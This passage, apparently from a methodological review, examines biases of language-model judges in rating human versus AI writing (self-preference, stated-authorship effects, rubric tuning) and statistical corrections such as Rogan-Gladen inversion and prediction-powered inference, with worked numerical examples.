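Here $a_i$ is how attractive the writer's text is to every judge, $b_j$ is how much the judge favors AI text from any writer, and $\gamma$ is the extra share when the judge wrote the text. Across the three kinds of description, $\gamma$ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a $\gamma$ of five points, so any preference the models had for their own text was small compared with their shared preference for AI text.

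The evidence that models prefer their own text also depends on the unit of analysis. Analyzing individual verdicts puts this preference, $\gamma$, almost four standard errors above zero, but results varied much more between writer-judge pairs than that analysis assumed. When Żatuchin shuffled which judge counted as the author of which text, 17 of the 120 possible arrangements gave a $\gamma$ at least as large as the real one. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The counts behind the analysis are public.

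Later work that Żatuchin reviews gives mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favored their own text and nine favored the other. Awuni and colleagues excluded each judge's own output and still found that judges gave models from their own family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points. Anyone ranking AI systems should therefore avoid judges related to the competitors. But when the comparison is with human text, a judge from another developer may also favor AI writing.

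Model judges do not favor AI text in every task. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Without being told who wrote each version, 13 model judges picked GPT-4's as the better match for the style 49.4% of the time, less often than people did (55.3%). Some of the models may have recognized Queneau's well-known book. Still, a bias measured on product descriptions is a poor guide to the bias on fiction.

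### Surface polish

Language-model judges may score AI text higher partly because it is smooth and predictable. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges give higher scores to text they can predict more easily, whoever wrote it.

One way to test whether style explains judges' preference for their own answers is to rewrite both texts in the same style and judge them again. Żatuchin reports that Chen and colleagues did this and found that the preference shrank by a third to a half. The test works less well for fiction, where style is a large part of what readers judge.

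Judges can also overlook features that a short program can measure exactly. Li and colleagues trained a model to continue published novels, rewarding it for high scores from a model judge. The trained model's sentences grew from an average of 13 words to 27, while the novelists' averaged 17. When the researchers added a reward for matching the novelists' sentence length, punctuation and similar features, the average fell to 20 words. A second judge, GPT-5.6, gave both versions the same score, 8.2 on a scale where the novelists score 10.

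### Stated authorship

Haverals and Martin also gave some judges correct labels and others reversed labels, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name. The table shows how often the judges picked GPT-4's text:

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels changed the win rate among model judges by 34.3 points, two and a half times the change among human judges. All 13 models favored the text labelled as human. The effect persisted when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". It also appeared in a second experiment with texts by 14 different models, where it was 25.8 points.

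The judges' explanations changed with the labels. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke this rule nine times. The judges picked that version in 11 of 38 verdicts when it was labeled correctly and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as a human author's. One judge praised it for leaving out the letter. In the second experiment, when a judge's two explanations both discussed whether the texts followed a formal rule, swapping the labels also switched which text the argument favored 30% of the time. For arguments about clarity, this happened 9% of the time. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of why the judge reached its verdict.

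Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorbed people's prejudice against machine writing during training. Researchers can easily avoid this bias by not telling the judge who wrote each text. They also need to remove clues such as an author's name or an opening line like "Here is the rewritten version", which Haverals and Martin deleted from GPT-4's output.

When the texts are labelled, a judge's bias towards AI prose can offset its bias against anything labelled as AI, so its win rate might be close to the readers' by coincidence.

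### Published papers against a model's sections

Li and colleagues tested newer judges in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper mainly about AI systems that do research. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers. A model read the rest of the paper and wrote the missing section at about the original length. A judge then read the rest of the paper and both versions, and chose the better one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges.

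Each judge saw the versions in both orders. The model's section won in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge.

These percentages match 33 and 44 wins out of 52, the number of sections the researchers had set aside from 13 papers for tuning and testing. If those are the counts, the Wilson intervals are about 50% to 75% and 73% to 92%. Accounting for similarity among the four sections from each paper would probably widen them. The lower result alone is barely distinguishable from 50%, but the higher one is well above it.

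The researchers also tried a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that the judge scores one at a time. GPT-5.6 wrote general instructions for producing a rubric for each paper. With these rubrics, the model's section scored higher every time.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, which listed the specific claims, methods and results that a good section should mention. A section that squeezed in a summary of the whole paper therefore scored well. The original sections lost points for leaving out details that their authors had deliberately put elsewhere.

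### Tuning the rubrics until the human text wins

Li and colleagues concluded that the judges were wrong and set out to correct them. Another model, Kimi K2.6, repeatedly rewrote the instructions for producing rubrics. In each round, it received the scores and the judge's reasons for 32 sections from eight papers. Its task was to widen the lead of the human-written sections "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". The researchers checked each version on 20 sections from the other five papers. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, wrote the competing sections, produced the rubrics and scored the results.

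On the check papers, the model's sections began 4.2 points ahead of the human sections on a ten-point scale, but by the fifth round the human sections were 2.8 points ahead. Most of the change came from the model's scores, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human scores rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The new instructions gave the most weight to keeping out material that belongs in another section, and had the judge count omissions in a section's favor. An abstract, for example, would lose points for giving exact results, although many readers want them.

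It is reasonable to expect the originals to be better, because their authors did the research and knew which points mattered. In similar experiments, Li and colleagues used novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners and Wikipedia articles that had passed an editorial review. They argue that models learn first from writing of every quality and then from the preferences of people who are not experts, so they don't learn to recognize the best prose at either stage.

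There is also evidence that the tuned rubrics measure quality. The human lead over GPT-5.6 was larger for better-written papers: 1.39 points for well-written ones, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for weak ones. The lead also appeared on papers not used in the optimization, and when GPT-5.6 did the scoring.

A judge tuned to prefer the human sections can't measure whether they are better, because Kimi K2.6 would have searched for criteria that favored them even if the model's sections had been better. Tests on new papers show that the criteria consistently favor human sections, but not that readers would agree.

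No human reader compared the originals with the models' sections. Muse Spark 1.1 rated the 13 papers the best written of 400, so the label "expert" is based on a model's opinion. The groups of well-written, average and weak papers seem to come from the same kind of rating. Even the weak human papers beat GPT-5.6, which could mean that the rubrics reward something typical of human papers, whether or not they are well written.

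The results also depend heavily on which model the rubrics were tuned against. Li and colleagues tuned three sets of rubrics, and between rounds they trained a smaller model to do well on them. They designed the second set to target that trained model's weaknesses, and it scored 7.0 on a scale where the human sections were fixed at 10. But eight of the ten models in their final comparison scored above 10 on the same set, including GPT-5.6 at 11.5. The published ranking uses each model's lowest score on the three sets, which puts every model below the human sections.

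The tuned rubrics may still be useful for training, where they only need to identify real faults. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's paper sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. Both texts in each pair came from an AI, so these comparisons don't measure whether the trained model writes as well as the human authors.

### How often model judges agree with people

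Several benchmarks check the verdicts of model judges on creative writing against people's:

| Benchmark | What the judge compares | Whose preference counts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Two human stories | Reddit voters | 73% (best judge) |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Two AI texts | Trained annotators | 68.7% (best judge) |
| WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese | Two AI texts | Trained annotators | 62.7% (best judge) |
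| Singh and colleagues | Two AI stories | One reader per pair | 40% (one judge, ties allowed) |

LitBench has 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories. Fein and colleagues balanced the pairs by length and made sure that the story with more upvotes was also the newer one, so that it had not had more time to collect upvotes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best off-the-shelf judge, picking the story with more upvotes in 73% of pairs. Models that the researchers trained on other Reddit stories reached 78%.

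With this many pairs, the standard error of the 73% is under one point. But the figure applies to pairs of human stories, and the same judge could do much worse when one of the stories is by an AI. If a judge likes smooth, chatbot-like prose more than readers do, this taste favors an AI story over a human one almost every time, whereas between two human stories it sometimes favors the better one and sometimes the worse one.

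A judge's overall accuracy doesn't measure whether its errors favor the AI or the human text. Suppose readers prefer the AI text in half of the pairs, and a judge agrees with them on 73% of all pairs. The judge reports an AI win rate of 50% if its errors are evenly split, and 77% if they all favor the AI.

Fein and colleagues found a sharp drop when they changed the kind of text. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write many stories for each of 40 prompts, then used one of their trained models to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Readers preferred the model's best pick 57% of the time and its worst pick 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices agreed with the readers' no more often than chance.

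*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts. The researchers screened out texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that judges had to choose on creative quality. The 14 off-the-shelf judges agreed with the annotators only 53.9% of the time on average. Doubao 1.5 Pro did best in English and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Chinese. Models that reason at length before answering had no consistent advantage.

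Specialized judges again did better. The best, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, reached 81.8% in English. In LitBench, however, adding written reasoning lowered a trained judge's accuracy from 78% to 72%, so it is unclear whether reasoning helps in general.

Readers in the study by Singh and colleagues could also call a tie, so random guessing would agree with them about a third of the time, rather than half, if all three answers were equally common. The judge agreed with them 40% of the time, but the sample was only 30 pairs, and the Wilson interval runs from about 25% to 58%. The judge and the readers agreed 63% of the time on whether the stories followed their instructions.

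Some of the disagreement on quality arises because readers disagree with each other. In a separate part of the study, three readers rated the same 100 stories, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.23 for craft and 0.04 for originality, where 1 is perfect. The average of their ratings was a steadier standard, and the model judges' scores correlated with it at 0.62 for craft and 0.44 for originality. A researcher who tests a judge against one reader per pair will therefore tend to underestimate how well it agrees with the typical reader.

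### Which remedies work for which bias

| Bias | Showing both orders | Controlling length | Using a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Removes the advantage but pulls the win rate towards 50% | No effect | Helps if the judges' habits differ |
| Length | No effect | Removes it, and perhaps some real preference too | Helps only if the judges differ |
| The judge's own text | No effect | Little effect | Dilutes it |
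| AI text in general, or polish | No effect | Removes only the part due to length | Does not remove a shared taste |
| Stated authorship | No effect | No effect | Little effect; hide the authors instead |

A panel's average win rate includes the average of its judges' biases. If one of five judges gives its own text an extra 10 points and the others are neutral, the panel's win rate is 2 points too high, but if all five give AI text an extra 10 points, it is 10 points too high. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, people picked GPT-4's product descriptions only 36% of the time, while each of the five judges picked them at least 77% of the time, so any average of the judges would also be at least 77%.

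A majority vote can make a shared error worse. WritingPreferenceBench includes a small set of English scripts, about 23 pairs judging by the reported percentages. On these, 13 of the 14 judges agreed with the annotators less than half the time, and the average was 32%. With so few pairs, this may partly be chance, but nearly all the judges erred in the same direction. If five judges were each right 32% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right only 19% of the time.

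Real judges make some of the same errors, so the nine models were only about as informative as two independent judges. A panel of several sizes of one model is likely to share even more errors.

A good panel therefore uses models from several developers and leaves out models related to the system under test. To detect a bias that all the judges share, researchers still need people to judge some of the same pairs of human and AI texts.

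## Correcting a model judge with human labels

A researcher can correct a model judge's win rate by having people judge some of the same pairs, called the *calibration set*. Comparing the human verdicts with the model's shows how often the model errs in each direction.

### Inverting the judge's errors

A judge can make two kinds of error. It can pick the human text when people prefer the AI text, or the AI text when people prefer the human one. Its *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is how often it picks the AI text when people prefer it. Its *specificity*, $q_0$, is how often it picks the human text when people prefer that. If people prefer the AI text in a share $\theta$ of all pairs, the judge picks it in a share

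$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The first term is the wins that people would agree with, and the second is the wins that they would not.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.60, so it is biased towards AI text. The measured win rate would be 40% if people always preferred the human text and 85% if they always preferred the AI text. It would be too high when the true win rate is below about 73% and too low when it is above that.

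Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the corrected win rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges. If the judge above picks the AI text in 120 of 200 pairs, the raw win rate is 60%. The corrected win rate is (0.60 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.45, or 44%, which puts the AI text behind the human text.

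It also makes the result much less precise, because the researcher has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity too. With $n$ judged pairs, $m_1$ labelled pairs in which people preferred the AI text and $m_0$ in which they preferred the human text, the standard error is approximately

$$SE = \frac{1}{q_1+q_0-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

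If each error rate comes from 100 labelled pairs, the three terms under the root are 0.00120, 0.00074 and 0.00025. The square root of their sum is 0.047, and dividing by 0.45 gives a standard error of 0.104, compared with 0.035 for the uncorrected win rate. The corrected 95% interval is about 24% to 65%, so the study doesn't show which side is ahead.

The divisor, $q_1 + q_0 - 1$, is Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that picks at random. Here it is 0.45, so the correction more than doubles any error in the judge's observed win rate. Errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity carry over at roughly their own size, but they can be large. A specificity estimated from 100 pairs could be off by 0.10, which is two standard errors. The corrected win rate would be 55% if the true specificity were 0.70 and 29% if it were 0.50. Even with unlimited judged pairs, errors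 in these two estimates would leave the corrected win rate with a standard error of 7 points.

Two hundred human verdicts on randomly chosen pairs would have given a standard error of 3.5 points without a model judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a smaller standard error than human verdicts alone. If the true win rate is 50%, the judge's two error rates are equal and its verdicts are free, its sensitivity and specificity must both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

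### When the bias cancels between two systems

Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for systems A and B. Subtracting one system's equation from the other's removes the constant part of the bias:

$$p_A - p_B = (q_1+q_0-1)(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

With a $J$ of 0.45, the observed gap between 60% and 53% corresponds to a true gap of about 16 points, so the judge gets the order right but understates the difference. Dividing by $J$ increases the gap and its standard error by the same factor, so a significance test on the uncorrected gap still validly tests whether the true gap is zero.

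All of this depends on the error rates being equal. Suppose people prefer each system's text to the human one in 45% of pairs. The judge's sensitivity is 0.85 for both, but its specificity is 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B, perhaps because A's prose is smoother. The judge then reports

$$0.45 \times 0.85 + 0.55 \times 0.40 = 60\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.45 \times 0.85 + 0.55 \times 0.30 = 55\%$$

The whole gap comes from the judge. With 1,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between the systems' scores, the gap would be about 3.5 standard errors wide.

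Correcting both win rates with A's error rates widens the false gap from 5.5 points to 12, because the correction divides the gap by 0.45. A's corrected win rate is 45%, which is right, but B's is 33%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data. Two judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows what each method made of the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large:

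| Method | Gemma's lead in biology (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4.8 | |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inversion, one calibration set for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inversion, a calibration set for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The first two estimates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The last method, which the next part explains, found the right winner but overstated the lead. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the judge's $J$ did not differ significantly between them, but inversion with a shared calibration set still gave Qwen a significant 8.9-point lead. Finding no significant difference in the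 judge's error rates is therefore not enough to justify using the same rates for both models.

These were exam answers, but error rates also seem to vary in preference judgements. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges' verdicts with people's votes on answers by Claude Opus 4 and three rivals. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini had a specificity of 0.74 when the rival was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it was Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from about 49 labelled pairs, so chance may account for some of the difference.

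A judge that often agrees with people can still misstate win rates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of pairs could overstate one system's win rate by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for systems more than 30 points apart. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated significance tests on uncorrected judge scores when there was no true difference. In one case, about 37% of the tests were significant instead of 5%, even though the judge's agreement with people was high (a kappa of 0.81).

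### Prediction-powered inference

A second method does not need the sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's average is from people's on the labelled pairs, and moves the judge's average on the other pairs by that amount. This is *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \text{judge's average on the large set} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on the labelled set}$$

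Suppose a judge reads 2,000 pairs and picks the AI text in 60% of them. People and the judge both read another 200 pairs, drawn at random from the same source:

| | Judge picks AI | Judge picks human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer AI | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| People prefer human | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

On these 200 pairs, people prefer the AI text 45% of the time and the judge picks it 61% of the time, which is 16 points higher. Subtracting 16 points from the judge's overall win rate of 60% gives a corrected win rate of 44%.

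If $D$ is the share of labelled pairs on which the judge and people disagree, $g$ is the gap between their averages, and there are $n$ judged and $m$ labelled pairs, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{D - g^2}{m}$$

Here the judge and the human labels disagree on 68 of the 200 pairs, or 34%. The variance of the corrected win rate is 0.24/2,000 + (0.34 − 0.0256)/200 = 0.00169, which gives a standard error of 0.041. The 200 human labels alone give a win rate of 45% with a standard error of 0.035, so the researcher would have got a more precise estimate without the judge.

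This happens because the method replaces the variation in people's verdicts with the variation in the judge's errors. When errors are common, they vary more than the verdicts do. If the judge disagreed with people on only 10% of pairs and erred equally often in each direction, the standard error would fall to 0.025.

With the same 16-point gap, the break-even point in this example is about 25% disagreement. Disagreement that low is hard to achieve in creative writing. The best off-the-shelf judge on LitBench disagreed with Reddit voters on 27% of pairs, and the best on the English part of WritingPreferenceBench disagreed with annotators on 31%.

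### Giving the judge less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by letting the data decide how much the judge should count. They start from the human labels and add only a fraction, $\lambda$, of the judge's information:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \text{human average} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's average on the large set} - \text{judge's average on the labelled set})$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and if it is 1, the estimate is plain PPI. The term in brackets shows whether the labelled pairs were unusually easy or hard for the AI to win. The judge picked the AI text in 61% of the labelled pairs and 60% of the others, so the labelled pairs probably favored the AI slightly, and the estimate should come down a little.

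The value of $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{human}, \text{judge})}{(1 + m/n)\,\text{Var}(\text{judge})}$$

The covariance measures how strongly the two sets of verdicts vary together. In the example it is 72/200 − 0.45 × 0.61 = 0.0855, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238. This makes $\lambda^*$ about 0.33 and the estimate 44.7%, with a standard error of 0.033. The improvement on 0.035 is small, but using the judge no longer increases the standard error. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to people's, $\lambda^*$ would be zero and the verdicts would not affect the estimate.

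How much the judge helps depends on $\rho$, the correlation between its verdicts and people's. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally precise on their own:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{m}{m+n}\right)}$$

The table compares the methods for 200 labels and 2,000 other judged pairs. The first row is the example above. In the other two rows, the judge's errors are evenly split.

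| Disagreement | Labels alone | Plain PPI | Tuned PPI | Labels that would match tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 3.5 points | 4.1 points | 3.3 points | 225 |
| 20% | 3.5 points | 3.4 points | 2.9 points | 295 |
| 10% | 3.5 points | 2.5 points | 2.3 points | 475 |

In practice, the researcher estimates $\lambda$ from the same labels, so the method is guaranteed to do no worse than the labels alone only in large samples. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per system and does not apply the method with fewer than 15. Thirty labels are enough for the method to work, but the standard error is still about 9 points if the judge adds little information.

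The method also has a problem when a judge happens to agree with people on every labelled pair, because it then assumes the judge is perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented pairs to the labelled set, with one error in each direction. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the calculation now allows for errors by the judge.

### Do the corrected intervals contain the true win rate?

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones. They tried 21 true rates from 0% to 100% and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. The ordinary 95% interval around the judge's rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values near 75%, where the judge's two kinds of error cancel. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every value.

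They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate the win rates of six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 trials, they used a random tenth of the human votes for calibration and hid the rest. The corrected 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the three rivals of Claude Opus 4, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a tenth of the votes again served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals performed as follows:

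| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | From 0% to nearly 100% | |
| Inversion | 100% | 76–96 points |
| Plain PPI | Slightly more than 90% | 35–44 points |
| Tuned PPI | About 90% | 27–30 points |

The uncorrected interval never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and rival: GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both judges with Qwen3-235B. The splits reuse mostly the same comparisons, so the judge's win rate hardly changes between splits, and the interval tends to contain the true win rate in every split or in none. Coverage of 0% therefore means only that the judge's bias was consistently larger than the interval's margin of about 4 points.

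The intervals from inversion always contained the true value, but an interval 76 points wide is nearly useless. Lee and colleagues got much narrower intervals from the same formula. Their models ranged from Alpaca-13B to GPT-4, so the better answer was probably easier to spot, and they may also have had more labels.

The tuned intervals were valid but no narrower than intervals from the human labels alone, so the judges added almost nothing to those labels on these comparisons. With 41 to 49 labels and a win rate near 50%, an ordinary 90% interval is 23 to 26 points wide.

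Chen and colleagues also proved that, in large samples, inversion is always less precise than even plain PPI unless the judge is perfect. Inversion uses the labelled pairs only to estimate the judge's error rates, and leaves out how often people preferred the AI text in those pairs, which is direct evidence about the win rate. Fitting the same error model to all the data together, by maximum likelihood, uses that evidence and is as precise as tuned PPI.

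### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method beats tuned PPI. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected estimate is at most as precise as one from $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many human labels alone.

They then considered a judge whose agreement with the correct verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score on its own task. In that case, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the effective number of human labels. A study that needs 400 human labels without the judge would still need at least 200 with it.

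The result applies most naturally to exam questions, where the judge's accuracy can be compared directly with the model's. For a win rate, the condition is that the model wins at least as often as the judge agrees with people. A model that truly wins 80% of the time meets this condition if the judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs. A model that wins about half the time does not, because almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that.

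Near parity, the bound based on the correlation still applies, and it is not much more generous. If the true win rate is 50% and the judge's errors are evenly split, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

| Agreement with people | Most that 100 labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 60% | 104 |
| 73% (LitBench's best off-the-shelf judge) | 127 |
| 78% (LitBench's best trained judge) | 146 |
| 85% | 196 |
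| 90% | 278 |

At about 85% agreement, inversion also only just matches using the human labels alone. Depending on the formula, the same judge and labels can therefore reduce the labelling needed by half or not at all.

In practice, the savings in human labels have been modest. On MT-Bench, where experts chose between chatbots' answers, using GPT-4 as the judge would have less than doubled the value of the labels for all six models tested. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. These judges are old, and the limit would be higher for a judge that agrees with readers more closely. Dorner and colleagues note that judging can be much easier than doing the task, and that training a specialized judge can help. Both are possible for fiction, since a reader can judge a novel without being able to write one.

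Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if its $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, which makes the human labels worth about one and a half times their number, and not worth using if it is below 0.2. The judge in the PPI example has a $\rho^2$ of 0.12, too low by this standard. A small pilot can estimate $\rho^2$ before anyone pays for 2,000 judgements.

### Where the labels come from

PPI requires the labelled pairs to be a random sample of the pairs in the study. Suppose people label only pairs with beginners' texts, where the model's true win rate is 65%, compared with 45% in the whole study. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.60, the judge's win rate for the model is 69% on the labelled pairs and 60% in the whole study. PPI subtracts the 4-point difference between 69% and 65% from the 60%, which gives 56% instead of the true 45%.

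Inversion gives the right answer here because the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason when the labels come from an earlier study with a different win rate. But the error rates may differ between sets. A judge may be accurate on essays but poor on dialogue, so error rates estimated from essays could give the wrong correction for short stories. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long texts, which requires enough labels in each group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of its correction for judges whose accuracy varies across outputs.

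The safest design for a new study is to draw the labelled prompts at random from every genre and use tuned PPI. A study that compares two systems should have people judge both systems' texts on the same prompts. The researcher can then apply tuned PPI to the difference between the two scores on each prompt, which corrects for a judge that favors one system and keeps the benefit of pairing. PPI also works with item scores of 0.5, whereas inversion needs a larger table of error rates for those scores and more labels to estimate it.

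Researchers also have to finish adjusting the judge before they use the human labels to correct its results. If they rewrite its instructions after reading the pairs on which it disagreed with people, it will do better on those pairs than on new ones, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends adjusting the judge on a separate set of labelled pairs.

Both methods treat the labelled pairs as independent. If five authors wrote all the human texts, or three readers supplied all the labels, the standard error has to account for the resulting dependence between pairs, as it would without a model judge. The correction removes the judge's bias relative to the readers who supplied the labels, so the corrected win rate reflects those readers' taste.

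The number of readers per pair affects what the corrected win rate means. Suppose that in every pair, 60% of readers would prefer the AI text. The win rate is 60% if one randomly chosen reader judges each pair, but 100% if a very large panel decides by majority vote. Both figures are valid, but a judge calibrated to single-reader labels will not estimate the majority-vote win rate, or vice versa.

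The labels should also come from the readers the claim is about. Trained writers and general readers disagreed in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, so correcting the same model judge with each group's labels would give two different win rates.
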